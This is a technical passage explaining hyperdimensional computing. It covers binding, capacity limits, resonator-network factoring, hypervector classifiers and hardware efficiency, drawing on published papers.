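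Permutation is a fixed reordering of the entries, written ρ. For example, ρ could move every entry one place to the right and the last entry to the front. The permuted vector looks unrelated to the original, but the reverse reordering recovers it exactly, and two vectors permuted the same way stay as similar as they were. Permutation makes up for two weaknesses of entrywise multiplication. First, a ⊙ b equals b ⊙ a, so the product doesn't record order, whereas a ⊙ ρ(b) differs from b ⊙ ρ(a). Second, a ⊙ a is a vector of 1s whatever a was, whereas a ⊙ ρ(a) isn't.

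### Compressed tensor products

The tensor product of two vectors with 10,000 entries is a grid of 100 million numbers. Multiply-add-permute keeps only the diagonal of that grid, where the first entry of one vector meets the first entry of the other, the second meets the second, and so on. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the early 1990s, use the whole grid but add its numbers together in groups. For vectors with three entries, the bound vector z is:

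z₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃ + a₃b₂

z₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₃b₃

z₃ = a₁b₃ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₁

Each line adds up one diagonal of the grid, wrapping around at the edge. Mathematicians call this circular convolution.

On average, compressed vectors give the same similarities between role-filler pairs as full tensor products, typically with an error of about 1/√D. Compression loses the exact recovery that dual role vectors allow, so a filler recovered from a compressed sum always contains some noise.

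Because of this difference, researchers disagree about whether tensor products belong to the field. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, include them but say the answer depends on whether a fixed size is required. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025), which builds a version of the programming language Lisp from hypervectors, makes fixed size part of the definition.

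The main fixed-size families differ in their entries and in how they bind:

| Family | Entries | Binding | Unbinding | Recovery from a single pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holographic reduced representations (Plate) | Real numbers | Circular convolution | Circular correlation | Approximate |
| Phase version of these (Plate) | Angles | Add the angles | Subtract the angles | Exact |
| Binary spatter codes (Kanerva) | 0 or 1 | XOR | XOR | Exact |
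| Multiply-add-permute (Gayler) | +1 or −1 | Entrywise product | Entrywise product | Exact |
| Sparse block codes (Laiho and others) | Blocks with a single 1 in each | Add the positions of the 1s | Subtract the positions | Exact |

Several of these are closely related. XOR gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. If 0 is written as +1 and 1 as −1, XOR becomes multiplication, so binary spatter codes are multiply-add-permute in another notation. Both are also the phase version limited to two angles, 0° and 180°. A sparse block code allows more angles. In a block of 20 positions, binding position 7 to position 15 gives 22, which wraps around to 2, much as angles wrap around a circle.

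Kleyko and colleagues attribute the variety to research groups that started independently and made different assumptions. The field still has no agreed definition of binding. In every family in the table, the bound vector is dissimilar to its inputs, but it stays similar to them in sparse binary distributed representations, a family not in the table.

### The dollar of Mexico

People who hear the phrase "the dollar of Mexico" understand that it means the peso. In Kanerva's 2009 article, hypervector arithmetic reaches the same answer from two facts about each country. The version in *What We Mean When We Say "What's the Dollar of Mexico?"* (2010) uses three. It needs nine random vectors: three for the roles of name, capital and money, and six for the fillers. Each country is a sum of three role-filler pairs:

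US = name ⊙ usa + capital ⊙ washington + money ⊙ dollar

MX = name ⊙ mexico + capital ⊙ mexico-city + money ⊙ peso

Multiplying US by MX gives nine terms. In three of them, both factors have the same role, which cancels:

US ⊙ MX = usa ⊙ mexico + washington ⊙ mexico-city + dollar ⊙ peso + six other terms

Each of the six others mixes two roles, as in name ⊙ usa ⊙ capital ⊙ mexico-city, and is nearly orthogonal to all nine original vectors. The product therefore pairs each item with its counterpart in the other country. To find the counterpart of the dollar, multiply by its vector:

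dollar ⊙ US ⊙ MX = peso + eight other terms

The result is a sum of nine nearly orthogonal vectors of equal length, so its cosine with each of them is about 1/√9, or 1/3. One of the nine is the vector for the peso. The other eight are not in the codebook, the system's list of known hypervectors. For vectors of 10,000 entries, the result's cosine with every codebook item except the peso is typically about 0.01 above or below zero. A lookup called clean-up memory then compares the result with everything in the codebook and returns the nearest item, the peso.

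The calculation works without identifying "money" as the role that the two currencies share. A more literal method would take two steps. First, multiplying US by the dollar vector gives a noisy version of the money vector, with a cosine of about 0.58 to the original, and clean-up removes the noise. Then multiplying MX by the clean money vector gives a noisy version of the peso vector, again with a cosine of about 0.58. The one-step method is shorter but noisier, because it multiplies two sums together, including their noise terms.

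The example depends on the two countries having nothing in common. Ecuador uses the US dollar, so its record contains money ⊙ dollar, just as the American one does. When the two records are multiplied, the product of these terms is a vector of 1s, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged. The result of asking for the Washington of Ecuador therefore has a cosine of about 1/3 with both Quito and Washington, and which one the clean-up memory returns depends on random noise. Excluding the item named in the question from the possible answers would fix this case, but it would give the wrong answer for the dollar of Ecuador, which is the dollar.

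Kanerva reports the same kind of failure when the mapping is a rule of inference. A rule vector computed from one example of "a mother's son's child is her grandchild" works on a new family. But a rule for "a brother's brother is a brother" has the same relation in its premises and its conclusion, so its vector also contains the vector of 1s. When this vector is applied to a new case, it returns a premise instead of the conclusion. Kanerva considers it an advantage that the algebra shows exactly why this happens.

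### Sequences and trees

A sequence can use permutation to mark position. The letters of "dog" become:

dog = d + ρ(o) + ρ²(g)

where ρ² means applying ρ twice. To read the second letter, reverse the permutation once. The sum becomes ρ⁻¹(d) + o + ρ(g), and clean-up returns "o". To add a letter, a system can permute the whole sum once and add the new letter's vector, which takes the same amount of work however long the sequence is. Positions then count back from the most recent letter.

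This encoding makes strings similar when they have the same letters in the same places. "Dog" and "dot" share two terms out of three, so their cosine is about 2/3, while "dog" and "god" share only the middle letter and have a cosine of about 1/3. But "now" and "snow" have unrelated vectors, because the extra letter shifts all the others. To make shifted strings similar, designers can use permutations that move only some of the entries, so that a letter has similar vectors in neighbouring positions. If a task needs similar strings to have dissimilar vectors, they can multiply the terms instead of adding them, which makes "dog" and "dot" nearly orthogonal.

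Trees need roles for the left and right branches. Take the sentence "Old dogs bark", with "old dogs" as the left branch and "bark" as the right. The inner branch is:

phrase = left ⊙ old + right ⊙ dogs

The obvious way to put it into the larger tree is to multiply it by "left" again, but this fails in multiply-add-permute. The first term would become left ⊙ left ⊙ old, which is just "old", with no record of its place. The second would become left ⊙ right ⊙ dogs, which is also the code for "dogs" as the left half of a right branch. Permuting the phrase before binding it prevents both problems:

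sentence = left ⊙ ρ(phrase) + right ⊙ bark

To find the right half of the left branch, the system multiplies by "left", reverses the permutation and multiplies by "right". The result is "dogs" plus two noise terms, and its cosine with "dogs" is about 0.58. The sentence vector has no more components than the vector for a single word, but every extra leaf adds noise, which limits how much one vector can hold. Decoding also requires knowing how the tree was built, because the 10,000 numbers don't mark where one part ends and the next begins.

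Binding also makes a vector built only from role-filler pairs look unrelated to any of its fillers, so a search for everything that involves Spot would miss the episode in which Spot bites Jane. Kleyko and colleagues describe how Plate addressed this by adding the plain vectors for "bite", "Spot" and "Jane" to the sum alongside the bound pairs. The episode then resembles other episodes with the same participants, regardless of who bit whom.

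### Jackendoff's four challenges

In 2002 the linguist Ray Jackendoff set out four things that a neural theory of language must explain, and argued that the usual network models could not explain them. Gayler replied in 2003 with *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, which gave the field one of its names.

Jackendoff's first challenge is the scale of the binding problem. His example is "The little star's beside a big star", and Gayler counts roughly 130 tokens and 160 relations in Jackendoff's full analysis of its sounds, grammar and meaning. A listener binds all of these in the time it takes to understand the sentence, even if the sentence is new to them. Gayler answers that binding hypervectors takes a single pass of multiplication, requires no training and works equally well for new and familiar combinations.

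This shows that a vector can represent the structure, but not how a listener works out that structure. Something has to determine that "little" goes with the first star and "big" with the second before multiplication can bind them. Gayler says that a circuit can easily fill in a fixed template, but concedes that no available architecture could yet build whatever structure the input requires.

Jackendoff calls the second challenge the problem of two, because the sentence mentions two stars. Adding "star" to itself gives only a longer vector in the same direction. Binding each star to its size seems to help, since little ⊙ star and big ⊙ star are unrelated vectors. But a little star and a red star would then be:

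little ⊙ star + red ⊙ star = (little + red) ⊙ star

This could equally describe one little red star. Gayler solves the problem by describing each star separately as a set of role-filler pairs, then binding the description to a permuted copy of itself. The copy acts as a label that keeps the properties of one star together. Two stars with identical descriptions still get identical vectors, which Gayler considers "quite reasonable". This is less convincing for a sentence about two distinct stars with identical properties, because the system would have to distinguish them in some other way, such as by their roles in the sentence.

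The third challenge concerns variables. A grammatical rule has slots that many different words can fill, usually with a restriction on the type of word. For Gayler, any vector can serve as a variable. The product x ⊙ b is an instruction to put b in place of x, and multiplying a structure by it carries out the substitution:

(x ⊙ b) ⊙ (x ⊙ y) = b ⊙ y

A symbolic rule would change only the relevant part of an expression, but this multiplication acts on the whole expression. In Kanerva's example, a record has three role-filler pairs and only one filler should change. The multiplication changes that filler correctly but turns the other two pairs into noise. The result still resembles the intended record, with a cosine of about 1/3, but a system that needs the other two pairs has to restore them by other means. Gayler also relies on the structure of the grammar to restrict types and doesn't show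 how the vectors would enforce the restriction.

Jackendoff's fourth challenge is that the same structure has to work the same way in working memory and long-term memory. Most networks hold current items as vectors of activations and long-term knowledge as matrices of connection weights. In a vector-symbolic architecture, both can be vectors of the same length, which solves the problem of format, and storing a new association takes one addition. Gayler names some ways a brain might store associations, such as changing its synapses, but offers no evidence that it uses any of them.

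In 2006 Frank van der Velde and Marc de Kamps answered Jackendoff differently, proposing a "neural blackboard" in which circuits temporarily link groups of neurons for words to groups for grammatical roles. Gayler responded that vector-symbolic architectures were a viable alternative. Kleyko and colleagues, who work in the field and wrote much later, say only that hypervectors address such challenges "to a varying degree". Gayler also acknowledged that his systems, unlike ordinary networks, could not make up for a mediocre design through training, so good performance depended on good design.

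### Where similarity comes from

None of these operations gives a hypervector a meaning. If a program draws random vectors for "chimpanzee", "gorilla" and "trout", the three vectors are about equally dissimilar, as in a local code, even though each concept is distributed over thousands of entries.

Similarity has to come from an encoder, a procedure that assigns related vectors to related things. Bundling can do this for the three animals. If each property has its own random vector, then:

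chimpanzee = backbone + hair + hands + tool use

gorilla = backbone + hair + hands

The cosine is about 0.87, the same as in the six-unit code for these animals, because the two sums share three terms. *Analogical Reasoning Within a Conceptual Hyperspace* (2024) also builds concepts from their properties, but places them along graded dimensions rather than listing them.

Numbers need a different method, since random vectors for 20 °C and 21 °C would be as unrelated as those for 20 °C and 50 °C. One method draws a random vector for each end of the scale and builds each value in between from the first part of one and the last part of the other. On a scale from 0 to 50 °C, the vector for 20 °C takes its first 60% of entries from the 0 °C vector and the remaining 40% from the 50 °C vector. Its cosine with the vector for 25 °C is then about 0.9, and with the vector for 50 °C about 0.4.

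An encoder can also learn similarities from data. In random indexing, which Kanerva describes, each document gets a random vector, and a word's vector is the sum of the vectors of all the documents that contain it. "Sugar" and "salt" occur in many of the same documents, so their vectors are similar even though the document vectors are random. Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware*, add that a system can learn the starting vectors too, instead of using random ones.

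A poor encoder can cancel out the advantages of the algebra. When researchers turned the pixels of handwritten digits directly into hypervectors, the classifiers did worse than a simple method that gives each image the label of the known examples with the most similar raw pixels. Later systems often run the image through a trained neural network first and build hypervectors from the network's activations.

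## How much a hypervector holds and how its parts are recovered

When a record holds three role-filler pairs, unbinding returns a vector whose cosine with the original filler is about 0.58, and clean-up memory easily finds the right one. With a hundred pairs, the cosine falls to 0.1, and clean-up may still work, depending on the number of dimensions and the size of the codebook.

### The capacity of a sum

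Suppose a record is the sum of k role-filler pairs, built from random vectors with D entries of +1 or −1. Unbinding one role gives its filler plus k − 1 terms that look random. Clean-up then picks the codebook vector that has the largest dot product with this result.

For the right filler, the dot product is D plus noise. Each of the k − 1 other terms contributes a random number with a standard deviation of √D, so the total noise is about √((k − 1)D). For a wrong filler, all k terms are noise, with a standard deviation of √(kD). The difference between the two dot products has a mean of D and a variance of (k − 1)D + kD, or (2k − 1)D. Measured in standard deviations, the right filler's lead over any given wrong one is therefore

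D / √((2k − 1)D) = √(D / (2k − 1))

When a hypervector stores 100 pairs, the codebook has 1,000 vectors, and each vector has 10,000 entries, the right filler's lead over each wrong one is about 7.1 standard deviations. The chance that any of the 999 wrong fillers scores higher is less than one in a billion. If the vectors have only 1,000 entries, the lead falls to about 2.2 standard deviations. Each wrong filler then has slightly more than a 1% chance of beating the right one, and on average about a dozen do.

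That average makes the shorter vector look worse than it is. Every wrong filler's dot product is compared with the same number, the right filler's dot product. When noise raises that number, few or none of the wrong fillers exceed it, and when noise lowers it, dozens may. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, derive a formula that accounts for this. In this case it gives the right filler about a 47% chance of ranking first, whereas treating the 999 comparisons as independent would give a few chances in a million.

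They also give an approximation for reliable recall. If the codebook has n vectors and the acceptable error rate is ε, the number of pairs a vector can hold is about

k ≈ D / (4 ln(n / 2ε))

For an error rate of 1%, this gives:

| Entries per vector | Pairs, codebook of 1,000 | Pairs, codebook of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 231 | 141 |

Capacity grows in proportion to vector length, and making the codebook a thousand times larger reduces it by only about 40%. The choice of architecture hardly affects capacity, since the same theory matched simulations of multiply-add-permute and of both of Plate's families.

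This kind of storage takes more space than an ordinary list. A list of 100 symbols from a codebook of 1,000 takes about 1,000 bits, whereas the record above needs thousands of whole numbers. For an alphabet of 27 symbols, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer find that a sum yields at most about 0.4 bits per entry, and it reaches that maximum only when it holds so many symbols that some are recovered incorrectly.

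### Worst cases and similar items

These figures describe a typical record. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) ask how long vectors must be to guarantee that a codebook works for every possible set of items. In the worst case, the small overlaps between vectors all add up instead of partly cancelling, so the required length grows with the square of the number of items in the set. For sets of 100 items from a codebook of 1,000, their bounds give about 1.5 million entries for a 99% chance of drawing a codebook that works for every set. For any one set chosen in advance, about 9,800 entries are enough to keep absent items below the detection threshold. Most applications need only this second guarantee, but it doesn't protect against someone who knows the codebook and picks a set that will fail.

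Similar vectors are a more common difficulty. Their overlap helps a system generalise but reduces its capacity. The chimpanzee and gorilla vectors built from shared properties, for example, have a cosine of 0.87. If a record of 100 pairs contains the chimpanzee and the vectors have 10,000 entries, the chimpanzee leads an unrelated animal by about 7.1 standard deviations but the gorilla by only about 2.6. Clean-up then returns the gorilla about once in 200 lookups.

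### Thresholding and nesting

Thresholding a sum, so that only the signs of its entries remain, reduces its capacity only modestly if done only once. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, prove that the required vector length still grows roughly in proportion to the number of items. For large sums, the vector needs about 57% more entries to make up for the lost precision.

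Thresholding after every addition is far more damaging. Clarkson and colleagues show that if a system adds vectors one at a time and thresholds each time, an entry of the result agrees with the first vector with probability 1/2 + 1/2ʳ after r vectors. For ten vectors, the result has a cosine of about 0.002 with the first vector, which is too small to distinguish from noise at 10,000 entries. Adding all ten first and thresholding once gives about 0.25. Slower forgetting can be useful because it lets a memory process an endless stream without filling up. If a system limits each entry to between −10 and +10, for example, older items fade over about 70 additions, by Frady, Kleyko and Sommer's formula.

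Nesting has a similar problem. A ten-level tree has 21 leaves if every node has three branches and only one of them leads further down. If the system never thresholds, unbinding a leaf's path gives a vector whose cosine with that leaf is 1/√21, or about 0.22, at any depth. Depth itself adds no noise, because multiplying by the roles on the path undoes the binding exactly. If the system thresholds at every level, the similarity halves each time and is about 0.001 for the deepest leaf. A full tree exceeds the hypervector's capacity either way, because ten levels of three branches make 59,049 leaves.

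Products of many vectors are also harder to analyse. The products a ⊙ b, b ⊙ c and a ⊙ c are not independent, since multiplying any two of them gives the third. For sums of such products, the vector length that Clarkson and colleagues prove sufficient rises steeply with the number of vectors in each product. This is an upper bound on the length needed, so shorter vectors may be enough in practice.

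### The factoring problem

Unbinding works only if the system knows every vector in a product except one. Asking which word is at a given place in a tree meets this condition, but asking where a given word is doesn't. Multiplying the tree by the word's vector leaves something like

right ⊙ ρ(right) ⊙ ρ²(left) + noise

and all the turns are unknown. The product resembles none of its factors, so looking it up in the codebook for single turns finds nothing.

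The obvious way to find the factors is to try every combination. Kent, Frady and colleagues (2019), in *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization*, calculate what this requires for four factors with 100 candidates each. There are 100 million combinations, and a search would try about half of them on average. Storing all the products in advance, at 10,000 bits each, would take about 125 gigabytes.

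Frady, Kent and colleagues (2020), in *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures*, introduced a faster method. Suppose s = x ⊙ y ⊙ z, where each factor comes from its own codebook. A resonator network keeps a guess for each factor, and each guess starts as the thresholded sum of the whole codebook, so it is a little similar to every candidate. To update the guess for x, the network does the following:

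1. It multiplies s by the current guesses for y and z. If both guesses were right, this would leave exactly x.
2. It takes the dot product of the result with every vector in the codebook for x.
3. It adds up those codebook vectors, each weighted by its dot product.
4. It keeps only the sign of each entry, which gives the new guess for x.

It then does the same for y, using the new guess for x, and then for z, and repeats the cycle until the guesses stop changing.

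One of Kent and colleagues' tests used vectors of 1,500 entries and three codebooks of 40, which makes 64,000 combinations. Each starting guess has a cosine of about 0.13 with every candidate. After the first multiplication, the signal for the right x is about 0.13 × 0.13, or 0.016, while the noise on each candidate is about 0.026. The right candidate gets more weight on average, but many wrong ones get more by chance. If the updates raise the similarity between the guess for x and the right vector to 0.3, the signal for y rises to about 0.04. A better guess for one factor improves the others, and the network often jumps suddenly from apparent disorder to the answer. The network solved all 5,000 problems in this test, while the optimisation methods in the comparison solved about 70%.

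### Capacity and failure

Kent and colleagues define a resonator network's capacity as the largest number of combinations at which it still identifies 99% of factors correctly, using at most one iteration per thousand combinations. In their simulations, capacity grows with the square of the vector's length, so doubling the length allows about four times as many combinations, but they have no proof of this relationship. Capacity was roughly a hundred times higher than for the six other methods they tried.

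The other methods always settle on an answer, but it is often wrong. A resonator network rarely settles on a wrong combination, because the next update from one is likely to flip about half the entries in each guess. However, it may never settle. It can repeat a cycle of guesses forever, or keep changing them without finding the answer, which becomes common as the problem exceeds the network's capacity. If the problem is much too large, even wrong combinations become stable. If the product is clean, a system can catch these failures with little computation by multiplying the factors it found and comparing the result with s.

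Real products usually contain noise. A resonator network working well below capacity can often find the right factors even when 30% of the entries in s have flipped. Frady and colleagues used this tolerance to read pictures of up to three coloured digits. Each digit can have any of 630 combinations of identity, colour and position, so there are about 250 million possible scenes. A trained neural network turned each picture into one 500-entry vector, meant to be the sum of one four-factor product per digit. The resonator network found the factors of one digit, subtracted that product from the sum, and started again on the rest. Most of the difficulty came from the neural network, whose vectors became less accurate as the number of digits rose.

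### Better factorisers

Randomness helps a network escape cycles. *In-memory factorization of holographic perceptual representations* (2022) used memory chips whose physical noise slightly changes each comparison, and reported up to 100,000 times the capacity of the original network in simulations. Generating such noise on ordinary digital chips takes energy and space, so *On the Role of Noise in Factorizers for Disentangling Distributed Representations* (2024) instead uses slightly different codebooks for the comparison and reconstruction steps. If the codebooks differ too much, the network can't stay at the right answer.

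Another option is to restart the network, as in *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026), which gives it six attempts of up to 80 iterations each. The later attempts start from randomly weighted guesses. The paper defines capacity as the number of combinations at which half of the trials succeed, so its figures aren't comparable with those for 99% accuracy.

*FactorHD* (2025) changes the encoding instead, adding a bundled term to each product so that the factors are easier to find. Its factoring time grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates per factor, while the time for earlier methods, according to the paper, grows faster than the square of that number. The method helps only if the designer controls how the system builds its vectors.

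To factor noisy products, *Coupled Inference in Diffusion Models for Semantic Decomposition* (Yeung, Zakeri and colleagues, 2026) borrows from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each guess moves gradually towards the vectors in its codebook and is also adjusted to bring the product of the guesses closer to the given vector. The tests used vectors of 1,000 entries with 10,000 combinations, and noise as strong as one or seven unrelated products added to the one to be factored. The table shows the share of factors that the resonator network and the best version of the new method identified correctly in each case.

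| Factors | Unrelated products | Resonator network | Best diffusion version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 25.6% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 59.6% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 7 | 10.9% | 45.4% |

The gains are large, but with seven unrelated products even the best version gets about half the factors wrong. Subtracting objects one at a time, as in the digit pictures, depends on getting the first one right while all the others are still in the sum.

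### Exact symbols depend on clean-up

A program can use the filler it finds in one record as the role for a lookup in a second, as a symbolic program might follow a chain of references, but a long chain of reasoning is possible only if the program cleans up the result of each step before the next. Suppose each record has 100 pairs and 10,000 entries. The first lookup returns a vector with a cosine of 0.1 to the right filler. If the program uses that vector without clean-up, the result of the second lookup has a cosine of about 0.01 to the right filler, which is no larger than the noise. If it cleans up the first result, it starts the second lookup with the exact vector, and each step fails less than once in a billion times.

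Clean-up also changes the kind of error. Damage or crowding makes a vector gradually less similar to the right one, but after clean-up the answer is either exactly right or a different symbol. If the encoder gave similar things similar vectors, a wrong answer is more likely to be a similar item, such as gorilla instead of chimpanzee.

A single hypervector can't grow the way the tape of Fodor and Pylyshyn's classical machine can. But designers can store a phrase as its own entry in the clean-up memory and refer to it with a new vector, so no single sum has to hold the whole structure. This removes the limit on depth, but the clean-up memory needs an entry for every such phrase, including each new one the system builds, much as a local code needs a unit for every item.

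## What systems built on hypervectors can do

Most working systems built on hypervectors are classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. They rarely use trees or nested roles. A typical classifier needs only an encoder, addition and a comparison with a short list of stored vectors.

### A classifier made by addition

Suppose a program has to recognise the language of a text. It draws a random hypervector for each letter and for the space, and encodes every run of three characters as a product, with permutations to mark the order:

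the = t ⊙ ρ(h) ⊙ ρ²(e)

Zhao, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Hyperdimensional Computing and Kernel Methods*, describe the standard procedure:

1. To encode a text, the program adds up the vectors for all its three-character runs.
2. To train, it adds up the encoded texts in each language, which gives one vector per language.
3. To classify a new text, it encodes the text in the same way and picks the language whose vector has the largest dot product with it.

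Different runs have nearly orthogonal vectors, so the dot product of two texts' vectors roughly measures how many runs the texts share. The vector for English is in effect a compressed table of how often each run occurs in English. The full table would have 27³ (19,683) rows, and the hypervector stores a noisy version of it in 10,000 entries.

Because training is only addition, the program needs to process each example only once, in any order. It can add another text or a new language later without changing the other vectors. A neural network usually goes through its training data many times, because each change to its weights also affects its answers on other examples.

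A plain sum gives every example the same weight, however redundant it is, as Dejonghe and Leroux (2026) point out in *THDC*. Many systems therefore add a step called retraining. The program goes through the examples again, and whenever it gets one wrong, it adds that example's vector to the right class and subtracts it from the class it chose. This is the perceptron algorithm, which dates from 1958. Zhao, Thomas and colleagues used 20 passes of it, so their accuracies don't reflect one-pass learning. Routh, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Compiler-Driven Approximation Tuning for Hyperdimensional Computing* that good accuracy typically takes extensive tuning of the settings, which offsets some of the benefit of fast training.

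### Why the encoder matters so much

Write φ(x) for the encoding of an input x. If x₁ to xₙ are the training texts in English, the score for English is

φ(x) · (φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)) = φ(x) · φ(x₁) + … + φ(x) · φ(xₙ)

The score is the new text's total similarity to the English examples. Statisticians call this kind of similarity function a kernel, and they studied kernel classifiers long before hypervector classifiers became popular. Thomas and colleagues describe the typical system as a fixed, often random, encoder followed by a mostly linear learner, meaning one that only takes weighted sums of the hypervector's entries.

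The encoder therefore decides what the classifier can learn. Suppose a lamp is on when two switches are in the same position. Let u and d be vectors for the first switch being up or down, and U and D the same for the second. If the encoder adds the vectors, the two classes come out identical:

on = (u + U) + (d + D)

off = (u + D) + (d + U)

Retraining can't fix this, because no weighted sum of these features separates the classes. If the encoder binds the vectors instead, the classes are nearly orthogonal:

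on = u ⊙ U + d ⊙ D

off = u ⊙ D + d ⊙ U

When a system binds two parts into a single hypervector, a combination missing from the training data resembles nothing in that data, even if both parts appear there. Hypervectors don't handle new combinations by themselves, so the designer has to decide in advance which parts should generalise separately and which only matter together.

### Accuracy against neural networks

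Zhao, Thomas and colleagues choose a similarity function that already works well for a kind of data and build an encoder to match it. Their method, NysHD, compares each input with a few hundred training examples, multiplies the list of similarities by a partly random matrix, and keeps only the signs of the results. The table compares NysHD with earlier hypervector encoders. The last column gives the best of four graph networks on the first three datasets, and a fine-tuned language model on the others.

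| Dataset | Test items | Earlier encoder | NysHD | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES (protein graphs) | 120 | 23.2% | 61.3% | 60.7% |
| NCI1 (molecule graphs) | 822 | 60.0% | 73.8% | 79.9% |
| Mutagenicity (molecule graphs) | 868 | 59.8% | 75.2% | 79.9% |
| Promoter (DNA) | 22 | 52% | 89% | 82% |
| Splice (DNA) | 628 | 43% | 72% | 92% |
| SMS (text messages) | 1,115 | 97% | 97% | 99% |

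NysHD trained much faster. On the text messages, it took 34 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning the language model took 2,846 seconds on a graphics card.

The comparison has several weak points. The datasets are small, and a single sequence in the Promoter test set changes the score by 4.5 percentage points. The language model for text was BERT, from 2018. For DNA, the researchers fine-tuned a small protein model, which is an odd baseline. Much of the improvement over earlier encoders also comes from similarity functions that others had designed for graphs and strings.

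Images are harder for hypervector systems. Dejonghe and Leroux train the hypervectors by backpropagation, the usual method for neural networks, instead of drawing them at random. With only 64 entries per vector, their system reaches 94.5% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, it reaches about 48.5% with 2,000 entries, about 20 points above the untrained version. Ordinary convolutional networks passed 90% on CIFAR-10 about a decade ago, and Dejonghe and Leroux accept that their result isn't competitive.

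Much of the gap comes from the encoder, which binds each pixel's colour to its position and adds up the pairs. With random position vectors, moving an object one pixel to the side changes its pairs as completely as moving it across the picture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, so it doesn't have to learn the object again in each place. Training the position vectors can help, but the system then no longer learns in one pass. At 64 entries, random vectors would also no longer be reliably close to orthogonal. A system with trained vectors that short is largely a small neural network with a particular first layer.

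### Energy use

Hypervector classifiers suit cheap hardware because they mostly compare long lists of +1s and −1s. *ReCIM-HD* (Fan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a chip that stores the class vectors in resistive memory. When a query arrives, currents from many memory cells combine on a shared line, and the resulting voltage represents a dot product, so the chip doesn't have to move the stored vectors to a processor.

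In tests on recognising speech and physical activity, searching entirely in analog memory used about 124 times less energy than a digital search, but was less accurate. If the chip processes the most important 10% of the entries digitally, it recovers between 1.9 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy and still uses 9.3 times less energy than the digital search.

In this mixed mode, the chip performs up to 44.2 trillion operations per second per watt. Fan and colleagues list 6 trillion for a chip that trains a convolutional network and 20.8 trillion for one that only runs such a network. The energy needed for a correct answer also depends on how many operations each method takes and how often it is right. The paper's headline figure, up to 20.1 times the efficiency of an earlier hypervector chip, is for the less accurate all-analog mode. The mixed mode is about 11.7 times as efficient as that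 earlier chip.

Speeding up the search also helps little if other steps take most of the time. Zhao, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Superposed Inference for Hyperdimensional Computing*, found that at 10,000 entries, encoding takes up the vast majority of the time. To reduce this, they scramble each of several inputs with its own permutation and sign changes, add the results, and encode only the sum. Each input has its own set of class vectors, trained to cope with interference from the other inputs, and the system reruns the least certain cases separately. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small cheap computer, this doubled the speed and lowered accuracy by 2.26 percentage points.

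Some of the largest reported energy savings come from comparing machines that run the same algorithm, so they are little evidence of what hypervectors contribute. In *ImageHD*, Arockiaraj, Parikh and Prasanna (2026) report that a reconfigurable chip used 383 times less energy per image than a server processor. Both ran the same pretrained convolutional network followed by the same hypervector learner. The chip's power figure came from its design software, and the system, which learned without labels, matched only about 19–27% of images to the right category.

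### Tolerance of faulty hardware

Hypervectors tolerate a good deal of damage, but noise and crowding draw on the same reserve. Thomas and colleagues prove that a system can correctly recover a set of s items if

ρ/L² + sμ < 1/2

Here ρ is the largest dot product between the noise and any vector in the codebook, L is the length of the shortest codebook vector, and μ is the largest overlap between two codebook vectors, as a fraction of L². A vector that holds more items tolerates less noise.

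*Hardware-Algorithm Co-Design for Hyperdimensional Computing Based on Memristive System-on-Chip* (Huang, Jaberi Rad and Xia, 2025) reports how noise affects accuracy on a real chip. The test was the language task above, with 21 European languages and vectors of only 512 entries. The encoder's random matrix came from random variation between memory cells. Accuracy was 96.71% in simulation and 90.71% on the chip, so the error rate nearly tripled.

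Most of the accuracy loss came from encoding. When Huang and colleagues ran only the classifier on the chip, accuracy stayed close to the simulation. The encoder uses one digit of each measured value to decide whether an entry is +1 or −1, so a small fluctuation can flip the entry. They had already switched to a less sensitive digit to reduce this. The experiment supports the claim that stored class weights tolerate noise, but query encoding tolerated it much less. Their classifier was also a trained perceptron, which they chose over a plain sum because it is more accurate.

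### From stored rules to Spaun

A hypervector can hold rules as well as examples. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II*, illustrate this with a turnstile that unlocks for a token and locks after a push. Each rule is a product of an input, the current state and the permuted next state:

rules = token ⊙ locked ⊙ ρ(unlocked) + push ⊙ unlocked ⊙ ρ(locked) + token ⊙ unlocked ⊙ ρ(unlocked) + push ⊙ locked ⊙ ρ(locked)

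The system computes what a token does to a locked turnstile by multiplying the sum by "token" and "locked" and reversing the permutation. The result has a cosine of about 0.5 with "unlocked", and clean-up replaces it with the stored vector for "unlocked". Researchers have built simple robot controllers in the same way, with sensor readings in place of states.

In 2012, Chris Eliasmith and colleagues published Spaun, a simulated brain that does eight tasks with the same 2.5 million neurons. Its tasks include copying digits, recalling lists, counting and completing patterns. It reads 28-by-28-pixel images and answers by drawing with a simulated arm. It recognised about 94% of handwritten digits. It uses Plate's holographic reduced representations, with vectors of 512 entries.

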